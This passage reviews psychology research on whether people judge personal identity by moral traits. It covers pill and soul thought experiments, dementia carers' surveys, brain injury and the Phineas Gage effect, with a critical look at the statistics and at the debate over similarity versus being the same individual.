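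The pills also differ in how much they remove. Psychopathy is a whole pattern of feeling and behaviour, so curing it would alter far more of a person's life than ending their enjoyment of rock music. The size of the change may explain some of the gap between the categories.

### Souls, rebirth and an old friend

Strohminger and Nichols next asked 318 people to imagine that a man's soul had moved into a new body that had none of his original traits. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that each of 66 traits would move with the soul. Moral traits scored highest as a category, but only about half a point above memories. Being a thief scored 4.58, slightly below liking rap music at 4.67. Fingerprints scored lowest, at 1.61, even though few things identify a person more exactly. People who didn't believe in souls ranked the categories in the same order as those who did.

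Strohminger and Nichols asked another 118 people to consider a case of reincarnation in which a person's "true self", meaning who they really are deep down, had survived into the next life, while more superficial traits might have changed. Participants saw pairs of one moral and one non-moral trait, and chose the one more likely to have survived. They chose honesty in 89 per cent of its pairings and wholesomeness, the moral trait chosen least often, in 58.5 per cent. Creativity was the non-moral trait chosen most often, at 46.6 per cent, followed by intelligence at 38.1 per cent. Messiness was chosen in 5.9 per cent.

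All ten moral traits in this experiment were good ones, so participants may have chosen them for being good rather than for being moral. Strohminger and Nichols reply that compassion and wholesomeness survived more often than intelligence and creativity, which people in earlier research had rated as more desirable. That answers part of the worry. But a forced choice also shows only which trait people put first, not how strongly they preferred it, so a slight preference shared by nearly everyone would produce a figure like 89 per cent.

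Mentioning souls and rebirth may also make people think of religion, and so of morality. The last experiment avoided this by asking 79 people to imagine meeting a friend they had known at 25 and not seen for 40 years. They read 56 ways in which the friend had changed and rated how much each altered his true self, from 0 to 100 per cent. The table compares the averages with those from the pill and soul experiments. A dash marks a category that an experiment didn't include.

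| Category | Pills (0–100) | Soul in a new body (1–7) | Old friend (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral traits | 60.7 | 4.73 | 62.3 |
| Personality | 51.8 | – | 45.3 |
| Basic cognition | – | – | 38.1 |
| Memory | 39.2 | 4.21 | 36.1 |
| Desires and preferences | 40.4 | 4.14 | 31.1 |
| Perception | 37.7 | 2.36 | 29.7 |
| Bodily features | – | 2.19 | – |

The results for the old friend are the clearest of the five. Every moral change scored higher than every non-moral change. The moral changes ranged from 54.3 for becoming humble to 74.1 for becoming racist, while the highest non-moral score was 50.2, for becoming adventurous. Changes to attention, planning and learning averaged only 38.1, even though they affect nearly everything a person does, so people probably weren't just responding to how much of the friend's life was different.

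Participants also estimated how many people undergo each change as they age. The rarer they thought a change was, the less it affected their view of the friend's true self, which is the opposite of what a theory based on distinctiveness would predict.

The comparison with memory is still not quite fair. The friend's moral changes include becoming cruel or selfish, while his memory changes are mild and typical of ordinary ageing, such as being forgetful or finding that childhood memories have faded. Participants did not rate a friend who had forgotten his entire childhood. All five experiments also concern imaginary people, which is why Strohminger and Nichols later surveyed the families of people with dementia.

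### Do other researchers get the same results?

Feldman and Wong (2025), in *Essential moral self remains unchallenged*, report that they successfully replicated the 2014 work and added comparisons between morality, ideology and religion. FORRT's online atlas of replication attempts, in its entry *The essential moral self*, lists theirs as the only attempt on record.

The added comparisons address a weakness in the original categories. Strohminger and Nichols counted religious piety as a moral trait in the pill experiment, where it got the lowest score of the twelve, and spirituality as one in the experiment about the old friend. But a person can lose their faith and treat everyone as kindly as before. Bruce Miller's patients with frontotemporal dementia, who changed their politics or religion, also illustrate that convictions can change independently of kindness.

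In *The moral self and moral duties*, Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu (2020) asked 290 Americans to think of someone close to them, such as their mother or a friend. In the story that followed, a mad scientist swaps this person's brain with a stranger's. Depending on the version, both patients are mentally unchanged afterwards, have lost all their memories, or have lost their moral consciences. When the patients were unchanged, 18 per cent of participants said that neither was the person they knew, compared with 40 per cent when the patients had lost their consciences.

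The rise is large, but most people still recognised their mother or friend in one of the two patients. Besides losing their conscience, the patients in the story no longer care about the people they used to care about, and they show no emotion when the scientist threatens to torture them. A participant who had picked her mother was therefore reading that her mother no longer loved her. Her answer might reflect the loss of that love as much as any change in her mother's morals.

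### Beliefs that everyone shares

Strohminger and Nichols suspected that philosophers had emphasized memory so much because those philosophers were thinking about themselves. Losing your memories might feel like losing yourself, even if your friends thought you were much the same. In *The Role of Moral Beliefs, Memories, and Preferences in Representations of Identity*, Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) tested this by asking 103 adults how much a pill would change them and how much it would change a stranger called Chris.

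The answers hardly differed between oneself and Chris. A change to widely shared moral beliefs, such as whether murder is wrong, scored 41 out of 100 for oneself and 43 for Chris. A change to memories scored about 36 for both. Changes to disputed moral beliefs, such as those about abortion, scored no higher than changes to memories, and changes to preferences scored about 28 for oneself and 27 for Chris.

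These figures support the idea of a moral self less than the 2014 results do. All are below 50, so on average people thought even someone who had changed their mind about murder would be closer to the same person than to a completely different one. Changes to shared moral beliefs scored higher than changes to memories, but the difference in this experiment was small enough to be chance. It was more reliable in a second experiment with 266 people, where moral beliefs scored 49 and memories 40. But the memory pill only altered how someone remembered an event, such as their saddest moment, without erasing the memory.

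Imagining a change to oneself is also different from living through one. Strohminger notes that people can judge how much they have changed only by remembering what they were like before, so severe amnesia would undermine that judgement. Patients may also be unaware of what they have lost, like those in Rankin's study who kept describing their old selves.

People seem protective of their own moral traits. Jason Riis, Joseph Simmons and Geoffrey Goodwin found in 2008 that people were reluctant to take drugs that would enhance traits they considered fundamental to themselves, especially empathy and kindness.

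People treat shared beliefs as more central to identity than disputed ones, even though someone's view on abortion distinguishes them from other people more than their view on murder, which almost everyone shares. Heiphetz and her colleagues suggest that shared beliefs matter more because a person who abandons them can no longer live easily among other people. In a third experiment, 115 people rated how much a change in each belief would affect their relationships in their community, and how important the belief was to them. Changes to shared beliefs scored 17 points higher on the identity scale than changes to disputed ones. Controlling for the effect on relationships reduced the gap to about 8 points, and controlling for importance reduced it to about 10.

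Heiphetz and colleagues conclude that relationships, not importance, explain the gap, but the two reductions are too similar to support such a firm contrast. Both ratings also came from the same people in the same sitting, so someone who expected to become a different person might have inferred that their friends would drift away, rather than the other way round.

### Children

*Who am I? The role of moral beliefs in children's and adults' understanding of identity* (Heiphetz, Strohminger, Gelman and Young, 2018) extends this line of work to children. The researchers interviewed 62 children aged eight to ten at a museum in the north-eastern United States. They asked the children to pretend that scientists had invented a pill that changes one thing about a person, such as whether they think hitting is okay, their happiest memory or their favourite television programme. The children answered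 by pointing to one of five stick figures, ranging from the smallest (no change) to the largest (an entirely different person).

Like adults, the children thought that a change in widely shared moral beliefs would alter someone more than a change in preferences or in disputed beliefs, such as whether it is all right to lie to be kind. But the children didn't reliably rank shared moral beliefs above memories, whereas two groups of adults who answered the same questions did.

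Other researchers have since cited this study as showing that the moral-self effect exists in children, but it supports only part of that claim. Children of this age already treat some moral beliefs as more than a matter of taste. It is still unclear whether they think morality matters more than memory, which is what Locke's followers would want to know. The children also judged changes to memories and preferences to be more serious than one of the adult groups did. The researchers who ran the study suggest that adults have had more time to notice that people can change their tastes, or misremember an event, and stay much the same in other ways.

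### Outside the United States

All the participants so far lived in the United States or were recruited there. Strohminger summarises research she did with Jay Garfield, Nichols and others, in which Hindus in India said that moral traits were more likely than other mental traits to move with a soul into a new body. Buddhist Tibetans gave the same answer, even though their religion expressly denies a lasting self. She thinks people across cultures believe the self is fundamentally moral, though she acknowledges that cultures describe the self in different ways.

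The Tibetan result is striking, but the questions were about souls, and both religions teach that how someone lives affects their next life, which gives their followers a religious reason to expect moral traits to carry over. Asking them about Jim the accountant or an old friend would be more informative.

Tibetans have also used memory to identify a person. Strohminger and Nichols mention that the search for the fourteenth Dalai Lama ended with a child who could pick out objects that had belonged to his predecessor. The test makes sense if only the real Dalai Lama would remember them. People may therefore use memory as evidence of who someone is, even if they think moral character matters more to what makes him that person.

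### Why would morality matter so much?

In 2014 Strohminger and Nichols offered two explanations for why people see moral traits as central to who someone is. One is that moral capacities are distinctively human, whereas even a tiny worm has a memory. The other, which they preferred, is that moral character is the best guide to whether someone will make a good friend, business partner or spouse.

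Strohminger later developed this into the more ambitious claim that the main purpose of perceiving identity is to track moral agents. Few animals recognise one another as individuals, and those that do are social. They need to remember who helped them and who cheated them in order to return favours and punish cheats. On her account, morality matters to identity because people judge identity for moral purposes. When they ask who someone is deep down, they are trying to find out whether that person will help or hurt them.

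The account explains several results that would otherwise seem odd. A potential partner's empathy matters, though nearly everyone has it, while his unique fingerprints don't. Recognising one's family matters far more than recognising film stars. Someone who no longer thinks murder is wrong would make a worse neighbour than someone who has changed sides on abortion.

But keeping track of an individual is a different task from judging his character, and the argument about animals is mostly about keeping track. Suppose a man borrows £500 from his neighbour, and then a brain injury in a car crash leaves him without a conscience. To get her money back, the neighbour has to recognise him as the man who borrowed it. She also needs to notice that he can no longer be trusted. If she treated him as a new person because his morals had changed, she would lose track of the debt just when she most needed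 to remember it. The need for reliable partners explains why people watch for moral change, but not why they would describe that change as a loss of identity.

Strohminger also considers a simpler explanation, that people judge others' identity by whatever they themselves value most. She and Nichols found that people who score high in psychopathy give morality less weight when judging whether someone has changed, and she describes this as the only time she had failed to find the moral-self effect. The two explanations are compatible, since most people may value morality most because they depend on others to behave well. But they differ for people who value something else more. If people project their own values, a daughter who loved her father mainly for his stories about the past might see him as more changed by Alzheimer's disease than by an illness that made him cold but left him able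 to tell them.

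## Do the families of dementia patients judge identity by moral traits?

Jim the accountant and the friend not seen for 40 years were imaginary, so the people judging them had no real relationship with them. In *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, Strohminger and Nichols (2015) studied the relatives of real patients. If people treat moral traits as the core of a person, families should feel more strongly that they have lost someone when a disease damages those traits than when it damages memory.

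### A survey of 248 carers

Strohminger and Nichols surveyed 248 volunteers from online support groups for the friends and families of people with three diseases. Of the patients they described, 76 had frontotemporal dementia, 114 had Alzheimer's and 58 had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), the most common form of motor neuron disease. ALS served as a comparison because it is severely disabling but mostly affects movement. About three-quarters of the volunteers described a spouse or partner, and they had first noticed symptoms eight years earlier on average.

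The volunteers rated how severe the patient's symptoms were, then how much the patient had changed on 64 traits. A separate group of 113 people had already judged how closely each trait relates to morality. Strohminger and Nichols used the 15 most moral traits, such as honesty, loyalty and compassion, and the 15 least moral, such as curiosity, humour and energy. They called the 15 least moral "personality traits". Finally, the volunteers answered four questions about identity and one about daily life. The table gives their average answers.

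| Question | Scale | ALS | Alzheimer's | Frontotemporal dementia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you still know who the patient is? | 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely) | 4.59 | 3.77 | 3.41 |
| Is the patient still the same person underneath? | 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely) | 4.22 | 3.37 | 2.99 |
| How deep are the changes? | 0 (superficial) to 100 (fundamental) | 54.0 | 75.1 | 80.6 |
| Does the patient ever seem like a stranger? | 1 (not at all) to 4 (all the time) | 1.41 | 2.02 | 2.30 |
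| How much has the illness impaired daily life? | 1 to 5 | 4.05 | 3.81 | 3.92 |

The three diseases impaired daily life about equally, so disability alone can't explain why relatives saw the most change in frontotemporal dementia and the least in ALS. The difference between frontotemporal dementia and Alzheimer's was fairly modest. Relatives of people with frontotemporal dementia thought the changes went deep, but when asked whether the same person was still there underneath, they chose the middle of the scale on average.

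### Separating one symptom from another

Comparing diseases can't show which symptom matters, because each disease causes several. Strohminger and Nichols therefore used a structural equation model, a statistical method that combines several imperfect ratings of the same thing into one score, based on what the ratings have in common. They combined answers to the four identity questions into one score for perceived identity change, and ratings of the 15 moral traits into one score for moral change. The model also estimates how strongly each symptom is associated with perceived identity change when the other symptoms stay the same.

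The strength of each link is a number called β. It is measured in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's scores spread around the average. For all 248 volunteers, the model was roughly:

identity change = (0.73 × moral change) + (0.15 × language loss) + five smaller terms + an unexplained remainder

If two wives report the same symptoms, except that one reports moral change one standard deviation greater, the model predicts that her score for identity change will be 0.73 standard deviations higher. An equal difference in language loss would raise it by only 0.15. Memory loss, personality change, depression, difficulty with movement and the length of the illness had no reliable effect. The model accounted for 65 per cent of the variation in perceived identity change.

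Personality change added nothing to the prediction once the model included moral change. Relatives may still have cared about all of these changes if patients who became less honest also tended to become less curious and less funny.

Strohminger and Nichols also built separate models for the two dementias, and the table compares the main results. The last row gives the comparative fit index, which measures how much better a model fits the data than one in which the variables are unrelated. A perfect fit is 1, and researchers usually want at least 0.90.

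| | All three diseases | Frontotemporal dementia | Alzheimer's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 248 | 76 | 114 |
| β for moral change | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| β for memory loss | −0.03 | −0.10 | 0.28 |
| β for language loss | 0.15 | −0.08 | −0.01 |
| Comparative fit index | 0.894 | 0.833 | 0.905 |

Moral change was the only reliable predictor in both separate models, even though Alzheimer's is not mainly a disease of conduct. This is the study's strongest result because it doesn't depend on comparing one disease with another. Strohminger and Nichols give the Alzheimer's figure as 0.56 in their text but 0.52 in their table and diagram, a discrepancy that doesn't affect the conclusion.

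### Does memory loss make no difference?

Strohminger said in the Association for Psychological Science's *How Others See Our Identity Depends on Moral Traits, Not Memory* that "memory loss itself doesn't make someone seem like a different person". She told The New Republic that memory loss did "not at all" predict how different an Alzheimer's patient seemed.

Her own figures don't support so firm a claim. In the Alzheimer's model, β for memory loss was 0.28, more than half the figure for moral change. Its p-value was 0.097, meaning that if memory loss made no difference, chance would still produce a link at least this strong in about one study in ten. The conventional threshold is one in 20, but narrowly missing it is not evidence that memory loss has no effect. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a plausible range for β of about −0.05 to 0.6. Memory loss might have no effect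 on how much a patient seems to have changed, or it might matter as much as moral change.

The combined model also measured memory less well than morality. It used 15 ratings for moral change but only one for memory loss, and a single rating contains more error, which usually makes a link look weaker than it is. The Alzheimer's model combined ratings of five kinds of memory loss, and its estimate for memory was much larger. When Strohminger and Nichols entered the kinds of memory loss separately, none had a reliable effect. We would expect that even if memory mattered, because the effects of closely related symptoms are hard to separate when they are in the same model.

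### Is apathy a moral change?

For frontotemporal dementia, Strohminger and Nichols measured moral change by symptoms rather than traits. They combined antisocial behaviour, reduced empathy, reduced inhibition and apathy into one score. The first three clearly affect how a patient treats other people. This is less clear for apathy, which the survey defined as indifference towards one's surroundings. In their earlier experiment, they had treated losing all desires and losing one's conscience as separate changes.

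Strohminger and Nichols put apathy in the moral group because its ratings rose and fell with those of the other three symptoms in the group. This is good evidence that the symptoms occur together, but not that apathy is a moral failing. A husband who says nothing all evening may seem uncaring to his wife, or he may just seem absent. They also left out blunted emotions, agitation and poor attention because these were too closely correlated with the moral score for the model to separate. The model therefore can't show whether relatives were reacting to a loss of concern for others or to a general loss of feeling.

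When Strohminger and Nichols replaced the four symptoms with the 15 moral traits, they got the same pattern, which partly answers this worry. The model still fits poorly, with an index of 0.833. They note that researchers generally recommend at least 200 people for this method, and only 76 described someone with frontotemporal dementia. The result is reasonable evidence that moral change matters in this disease, but the figure of 0.80 is too uncertain to show how much.

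### One carer answers every question

Each volunteer rated the patient's symptoms, traits and identity in one sitting, and judged change against a memory of the patient from years ago. An exhausted, resentful wife might rate her husband as less loyal and grateful and also say he seems like a stranger, even if neither judgement caused the other. Her feelings would probably affect her rating of his decency more than her rating of his memory, because whether he has forgotten their daughter's name is a matter of fact. The survey may therefore exaggerate the importance of morality compared with memory.

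The same problem affects what Strohminger and Nichols conclude about relationships. Volunteers who reported more moral change also reported more deterioration in their relationship with the patient (β = 0.59). Strohminger and Nichols then added perceived identity change as an intermediate step. The coefficient was 0.75 from moral change to identity change and 0.70 from identity change to deterioration. Multiplying these gives an indirect effect of about 0.53, leaving a direct effect of only 0.06. They concluded that moral change damages the relationship because it makes the patient seem like someone else.

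The influence could also run the other way, since a woman who no longer gets on with her husband may come to see him as a stranger. Strohminger and Nichols tested this and preferred their original account because the reversed links were weaker. But the relative strength of links in a single survey can't establish which change came first. The questions also overlap, because someone who says she no longer feels she knows her husband is already describing their relationship. The two scores would therefore be related even if neither change caused the other.

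*The quality of family relationships in dementia* tracked families for three years and found that carers felt less close to the patient as time went on, especially after the first year. Other parts of the relationship held steady or recovered after an initial decline. *Exploring Change Mechanisms in a Complex Intervention* reports interviews with carers before, during and after a support programme. Carers mostly described what dementia had done to the relationship before the programme, but talked more about their own behaviour and ways of coping during it. A carer's view of the relationship can therefore change without any recovery in the patient. To find out whether carers' views of moral traits, identity or closeness change first, researchers would need to ask the same carers about all three several times as the disease progresses.

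### Later studies of dementia

The closest later study is *She starts to be her old self again* (Harris, Baird and Harris, 2023), in which relatives described people with Alzheimer's or behavioural-variant frontotemporal dementia as they were before and after the disease began. Relatives thought frontotemporal dementia had disrupted identity more than Alzheimer's had, and they more often associated it with negative moral traits. Their assessments of a patient's moral character were also related to how far they saw the patient as the same self. The study supports the 2015 result by a different method, but it too relies on relatives to report both what the patient used to be like and how much the patient has changed.

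Lewis and Riley (2021), in *Are spousal carers’ perceptions of continuity and discontinuity within the relationship influenced …*, studied 35 people who lived with and cared for a spouse or partner. Their questionnaire measured whether the relationship felt like a continuation of the old one. It covers whether the patient still seems the same person, but also whether the carer has the same feelings, still feels part of a couple, and grieves for what has been lost. Carers felt less continuity when the patient's behaviour was more disruptive, but memory problems and depression made no reliable difference. However, the memory scale was unreliable, and the study was large enough to detect only strong links.

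Carers also felt less continuity when the patient needed more help with everyday tasks such as washing and dressing. Strohminger and Nichols had found that the three diseases impaired daily life about equally, but they did not include daily functioning in their models, so they couldn't tell whether a more dependent patient seems more changed than a less dependent one with the same disease. Lewis and Riley suggest that the need for help reflects the total amount of change. If so, relatives may respond to how much of a person's life is different as well as to how the person treats them.

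Almost all these measures come from carers, but Lewis and Riley describe an exception. In 2017 Poveda and colleagues tested how well people with Alzheimer's could read facial expressions and tone of voice, and asked their spouses about continuity. The patients' test scores were not reliably related to their spouses' answers. Spouses did feel less continuity when they reported apathy, disinhibition or agitation. Reading someone's feelings is not the same as caring about them, so the result doesn't refute the moral account, but it does show the need for evidence about patients' conduct from sources other than the carer who judges their identity.

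### Head injury and stroke

Relatives say similar things after sudden brain damage, but they don't always describe a moral change. In *Personality change after traumatic brain injury*, Burns, Jones and colleagues (2026) reviewed 101 studies of adults with head injuries. Researchers most often described the change as irritability (21 studies), followed by depression and mood swings (17 each). Only three studies mentioned loss of empathy. These counts cover what researchers included under "personality change", not what made someone seem a different person. Still, they suggest that families often cope with bad temper and low mood rather than a loss of conscience.

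Burns and colleagues describe research by Brooks and others in which 60 per cent of relatives reported a changed personality one year after a severe head injury, rising to 74 per cent after five years. A head injury doesn't usually spread through the brain as dementia does, so the increase may have come from relatives no longer expecting the person they knew to come back. The group had also shrunk from 55 patients to 42, which may have affected the percentages. In a smaller study of five women whose partners had changed after a head injury, three saw their partners as fundamentally different people, and their relationships kept getting worse.

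Patients may see the change differently from their relatives. Kaitaro and colleagues asked severely injured patients and their relatives about personality five years after the injury. Most people in both groups thought the patient had changed, but the groups agreed on almost none of the traits involved. In *Do You Remember Who You Are?*, Gligorov and Langston (2021) use the 2015 survey to argue that people with behavioural-variant frontotemporal dementia are more likely than those with Alzheimer's to lose their own sense of self. Such disagreement is a problem for their argument because the survey asked only relatives. Rankin's patients kept describing themselves as they used to be, which suggests that someone can seem like a stranger to his family while his view of himself stays much the same.

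Evidence from stroke is more limited. *Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage and Clinical Decision-Making*, a pilot study of people who had bleeding around the brain, quotes a relative as saying the patient was "not coming back" and was now "just someone different". Other relatives found personality changes hard to live with, but a few interviews can't show which changes matter most.

When a carer says that a marriage feels like a marriage to someone else, the carer may have changed as well as the patient. In *Supported storytelling through the 'Life Threads' approach for family members*, relatives of people with head injuries said that years of looking after someone had left them unable to recognise themselves. One had felt very close to the injured woman for four years, when she needed help, but by the time of the interview they mostly argued.

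### Carers who say the person is still there

Some carers see the same person despite severe disability. In Lewis and Riley's study, one patient depended on help for almost everything, yet the spouse's sense of continuity was exactly average for the group. The carer who felt the least continuity was looking after someone who needed less help than most of the other patients. Lewis and Riley stress that a carer can acknowledge every change and still feel that the core of a loving relationship has survived.

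Carers can lose that feeling when the patient forgets them. KFF Health News' *When They Don’t Recognize You Anymore* describes interviews with adults whose mothers had failed to recognise them. One said her mother felt like a stranger, and that she "might as well be visiting the mailman". This conflicts with the claim that memory has no effect on whether someone seems the same, but fits the earlier pill experiment, in which people thought losing the ability to recognise loved ones would change someone a great deal.

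Other relatives were forgotten but still felt a connection. Janet Keller's mother no longer knew that Janet was her daughter, but "always knew that I was someone she liked" and wanted to laugh and hold hands with her. Larry Levine's husband sometimes called him "the nice man who comes to visit". He eventually spoke very little, though Levine sometimes saw a sparkle of recognition in his eyes.

When carers say that someone is still there, they may be expressing a commitment as well as reporting what they see. *Enrichment of dementia caregiving relationships through psychosocial interventions* quotes the psychologist Tom Kitwood's definition of personhood as a status that other people bestow within a relationship. A husband might answer that his wife is "completely" the same person underneath because he refuses to treat her as anyone else, however much her honesty or memory has changed.

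Keller's account also suggests that warmth towards the carer may matter more than morality in general. A patient might cheat at cards and insult the neighbours but still be delighted to see his wife. Lewis and Riley wanted to test the effect of emotional warmth but couldn't find a carer-rated measure validated for dementia, so they used a communication questionnaire with only one item on expressing emotion.

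## Do these judgements say that someone is a different person, or only a worse one?

A relative who calls a patient "not the same person" may mean that he is a different individual, that he is very unlike his old self, or that he has become a worse man. Most surveys and experiments have used questions that don't distinguish these meanings. To separate them, researchers have compared changes for the worse with equally large changes for the better. They have also replaced questions about being the "same person" with ones that leave less room for exaggeration.

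### The Phineas Gage effect

Philosophers have often cited Phineas Gage as someone who changed so drastically that he seems to be someone else. Tobia (2015), in *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, pointed out that the Gage of the legend changed both a lot and for the worse, so his case can't show whether the size or the direction of the change matters. Tobia wrote two versions of the story to find out.

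Each of 140 people recruited online read one of two versions of a story about a man named Phineas. In the first, Phineas is extremely kind and enjoys helping people until an iron spike flies into his head, and the man who survives the surgery is extremely cruel and enjoys harming them. In the second, a cruel Phineas becomes kind. Participants then read that one character, Art, thinks one man went through some changes, while another, Bart, thinks Phineas died and a different person now exists. They rated their own view from 1 (strongly agree with Art) to 7 (strongly agree with Bart).

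The average was 3.26 for the man who became cruel and 2.61 for the man who became kind. This gap, which Tobia called the Phineas Gage effect, is modest. By a rough calculation, if we picked one participant from each group at random, the one who read about the decline would give the higher answer about 60 per cent of the time. Both averages are below the midpoint of 4, so both groups leaned towards Art's view that the man was still Phineas, though the group that read about the cruel man was less sure.

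Tobia found a similar gap with a story by Derek Parfit. A young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates signs a document giving the land to the peasants. He makes his wife promise never to let him revoke it, even if he loses his ideals, but in middle age he asks her to let him. In Tobia's reversed version, the young man opposes socialism and later wants to give the land away. Ratings from another 140 people on the same scale averaged 3.63 for the original story and 2.85 for the reversed one.

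The effect may not be specific to morality. In the novel *Flowers for Algernon*, an operation makes a man with a mental disability highly intelligent, but he later loses everything he gained. Tobia cites one commentator who sees the rise as the man's real identity emerging and another who sees the decline as a kind of death, though his intelligence rises and falls by the same amount.

Strohminger and Nichols's main comparison doesn't depend on whether someone changes for better or worse, because losing memories and losing a conscience are both changes for the worse. But people may think losing a conscience is worse, so their answers could partly reflect how bad they think each change is, rather than which trait makes someone who he is.

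### A good self underneath

People think more of the old Phineas remains when he improves than when he gets worse. A popular explanation is that they believe everyone has a true self and that this self is good. They would then see a cruel man who becomes kind as showing his real character, and a kind man who becomes cruel as losing touch with his. In 2014 George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe reported that people thought moral improvements reflected a person's true self more than moral declines did.

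Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated two of the 2014 studies with 803 Americans. Theirs was a Registered Report, meaning reviewers approved the plan before data collection began. They found the same effect, but it was smaller. When participants had to choose between fixed answers, the partial eta squared was 0.39 in the original (plausible range 0.25 to 0.51) and 0.20 in the replication (0.16 to 0.23). This statistic is the share of the variation in answers that the direction of change explains, after setting aside variation due to other factors in the analysis. The ranges don't overlap, so the first study probably overstated the effect, though 0.20 is still large by psychologists' usual standards.

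However, people see bad traits as more than surface behaviour. In Peer Community In's *Reply to decision letter #372*, Lee and Feldman tell their reviewers that participants thought morally neutral changes reflected the true self less than either good or bad changes did. People therefore seem to consider moral traits in general central to the true self, and good traits the most central.

Newman and Knobe argue that people think the same way about things other than people. They ask whether the USA would still be the USA without freedom of expression, or without social discrimination. Many people would say no to the first and yes to the second. But someone who says that a country without free speech "wouldn't be the USA" presumably still expects it to repay the USA's existing bonds, so they probably don't mean that it would literally be a different country.

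### Why does curing psychopathy score so high?

In the pill experiment, people judged that removing someone's psychopathy would change him more than removing his empathy would. This seems to be the opposite of what we would expect if people believe in a good underlying self, because the cured man should then seem more like himself.

But curing psychopathy changes more of a person than removing empathy does, whereas Tobia's two stories describe equal changes in opposite directions. The scale in the pill experiment also prompted people to estimate how much had changed. A man cured of psychopathy might be almost unrecognisable, yet his family might feel that he was himself for the first time.

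When Strohminger and Nichols asked specifically about an old friend's true self, the answers fitted the direction effect better. Among the moral changes, becoming humble scored lowest and becoming racist scored highest. These changes weren't matched in size either. A proper test would compare a pill that cures psychopathy with one that causes it in a kind person, but the 2014 experiment included only pills that take something away.

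In 2017 Sarah Molouki and Daniel Bartels studied how personal change affects people's sense of continuity. Expected changes might also disturb that sense less. Most people hope to become wiser and kinder as they age, so an improvement may seem like part of an ordinary life. But this can't easily explain Tobia's result, because people don't expect a brain injury to make a cruel man kind. If anything, they expect it to make someone worse, yet they doubted more that Phineas had survived when the injury made him worse than when it made him better.

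The patient's own attitude to the change could also affect whether people see him as the same person. The Brains Blog's *Neuroethics Symposium on Tobia’s “Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics”* describes a commentary by Jennifer Rowe, who wonders whether people would be more likely to see Gage as the same person if he knowingly embraced the change. Many patients with frontotemporal dementia couldn't do this, because they don't notice that they have changed.

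### Does Bob need a new passport?

In *Nothing Personal* (2018), Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom objected to this whole line of research, arguing that the experiments fail to distinguish similarity from personal identity, by which they mean numerical identity. In their example, Bob is generous and kind to animals at 20 but later robs shops and kicks dogs. He is now very unlike his younger self, but he is still the same person, so he doesn't need a new passport and still owes his taxes. Bloom has done research on the true self himself, as a co-author of the 2014 paper.

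De Freitas, Cikara and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Goodness Is the Essence of Personal Identity*, replied by reversing the example. If Bob robs shops and then becomes kind, he has changed just as much, yet people say he is still the same person. In their earlier research, belief in a morally good essence explained the difference between such cases, while judgements of similarity did not. They also took talk of a different person literally. Gage's family, they wrote, really felt that the man they loved was no longer there, and relatives of people with dementia feel the same when the person seems like an empty shell. In their view, passports and taxes follow legal identity, which stays with the body even when the person has gone.

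Starmans and Bloom replied in *If You Become Evil, Do You Die?* that you plainly do not. They accepted that a decline strikes people as a bigger change than an improvement, and the true-self explanation of why. But they argued that kindness can be the most important thing about a person, and that person can still exist after losing it. They compared the remark that Phineas Gage was "no longer Gage" with "I'm just not myself today", which nobody takes literally. They allowed that severe dementia might end a person's existence while the body lives on.

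They also argued that who someone is matters legally. If Bob died and surgeons moved Fred's brain into Bob's body, we would give the man who woke up a new name and legal identity, but we don't do this for people who turn nasty.

Starmans and Bloom have the stronger argument. De Freitas and colleagues show that "not the same person" means more than "unlike he was before", because people give different answers about equally large changes, but they don't show that it means "a new individual". Gage's case is also weak evidence for their view. Harlow attributed the remark that Gage was "no longer Gage" to his friends and acquaintances, while his mother continued to speak of him as her son.

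### Counting the people in the story

Some languages make the two meanings easier to separate. Vilius Dranseika and Renatas Berniūnas ran an experiment in Lithuanian, which, as Everett and colleagues explain, has one phrase, *tas pats*, for being the same individual and another, *toks pats*, for being alike. When the researchers explained this difference, participants were more likely to agree that someone who had lost his memories was still the same person. The experiment was about memory rather than morality, but it shows that wording can change people's answers.

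In 2022 Melissa Finlay and Starmans ran four studies with 2,446 people. They used simple examples with objects to explain the two meanings, then asked which one applied when a person had changed. Participants' answers indicated that the effects in the earlier experiments came from judgements of similarity. Most participants did say that a person had become a different individual when his whole brain was replaced with someone else's, but a substantial minority disagreed.

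Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues (2022), in *One—but not the same*, avoided the phrase in their key questions. They repeated Tobia's experiment with 301 people and Strohminger and Nichols's story of Jim the accountant with another 183. They asked the original questions and also how many people the story described, not counting minor characters. Anyone who thinks one man has died and another has taken his place should answer two. The researchers excluded the few who answered three or more.

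| What happens in the story | Average on the original question (1 = the same person, 7 = not the same) | Share who counted one person |
|---|---|---|
| Cruel Phineas becomes kind | 2.65 | 93.1% |
| Kind Phineas becomes cruel | 3.32 | 92.0% |
| Jim is unchanged | 1.93 | 86.0% |
| Jim has no memories | 2.73 | 90.9% |
| Jim has no conscience | 3.22 | 93.2% |

Tobia's effect replicated almost exactly when participants answered the original question, but it disappeared when they counted how many people there were. They also agreed strongly that the man after the accident had been kind before it and had become cruel because of it, which makes sense only if he was the same man before and after.

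The results for Jim are weaker than in 2014, when participants leaned towards saying that Jim without a conscience was no longer Jim. Here they tended to agree that he still was. The difference in responses between losing a conscience and losing memories could also be due to chance. Schwenkler and colleagues changed the story slightly, and they caution that one unreliable difference doesn't overturn an earlier finding.

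De Freitas and colleagues could reply that participants were just counting bodies. The brain-replacement result suggests that most people don't do this by default, since most participants saw a new individual in the original body. The minority who didn't may have been counting bodies.

### The debt, the house and the marriage

Suppose the kind Phineas in Tobia's story has a wife, owns a house and owes a bank $10,000, and that he wakes up cruel after the accident. If Bart is right that the man who wakes up is a different person, then the original Phineas is dead and the bank must claim the money from his estate. The house belongs to his heirs, so the new man would be trespassing if he went in. Phineas's wife is a widow, and she and the new man have never met.

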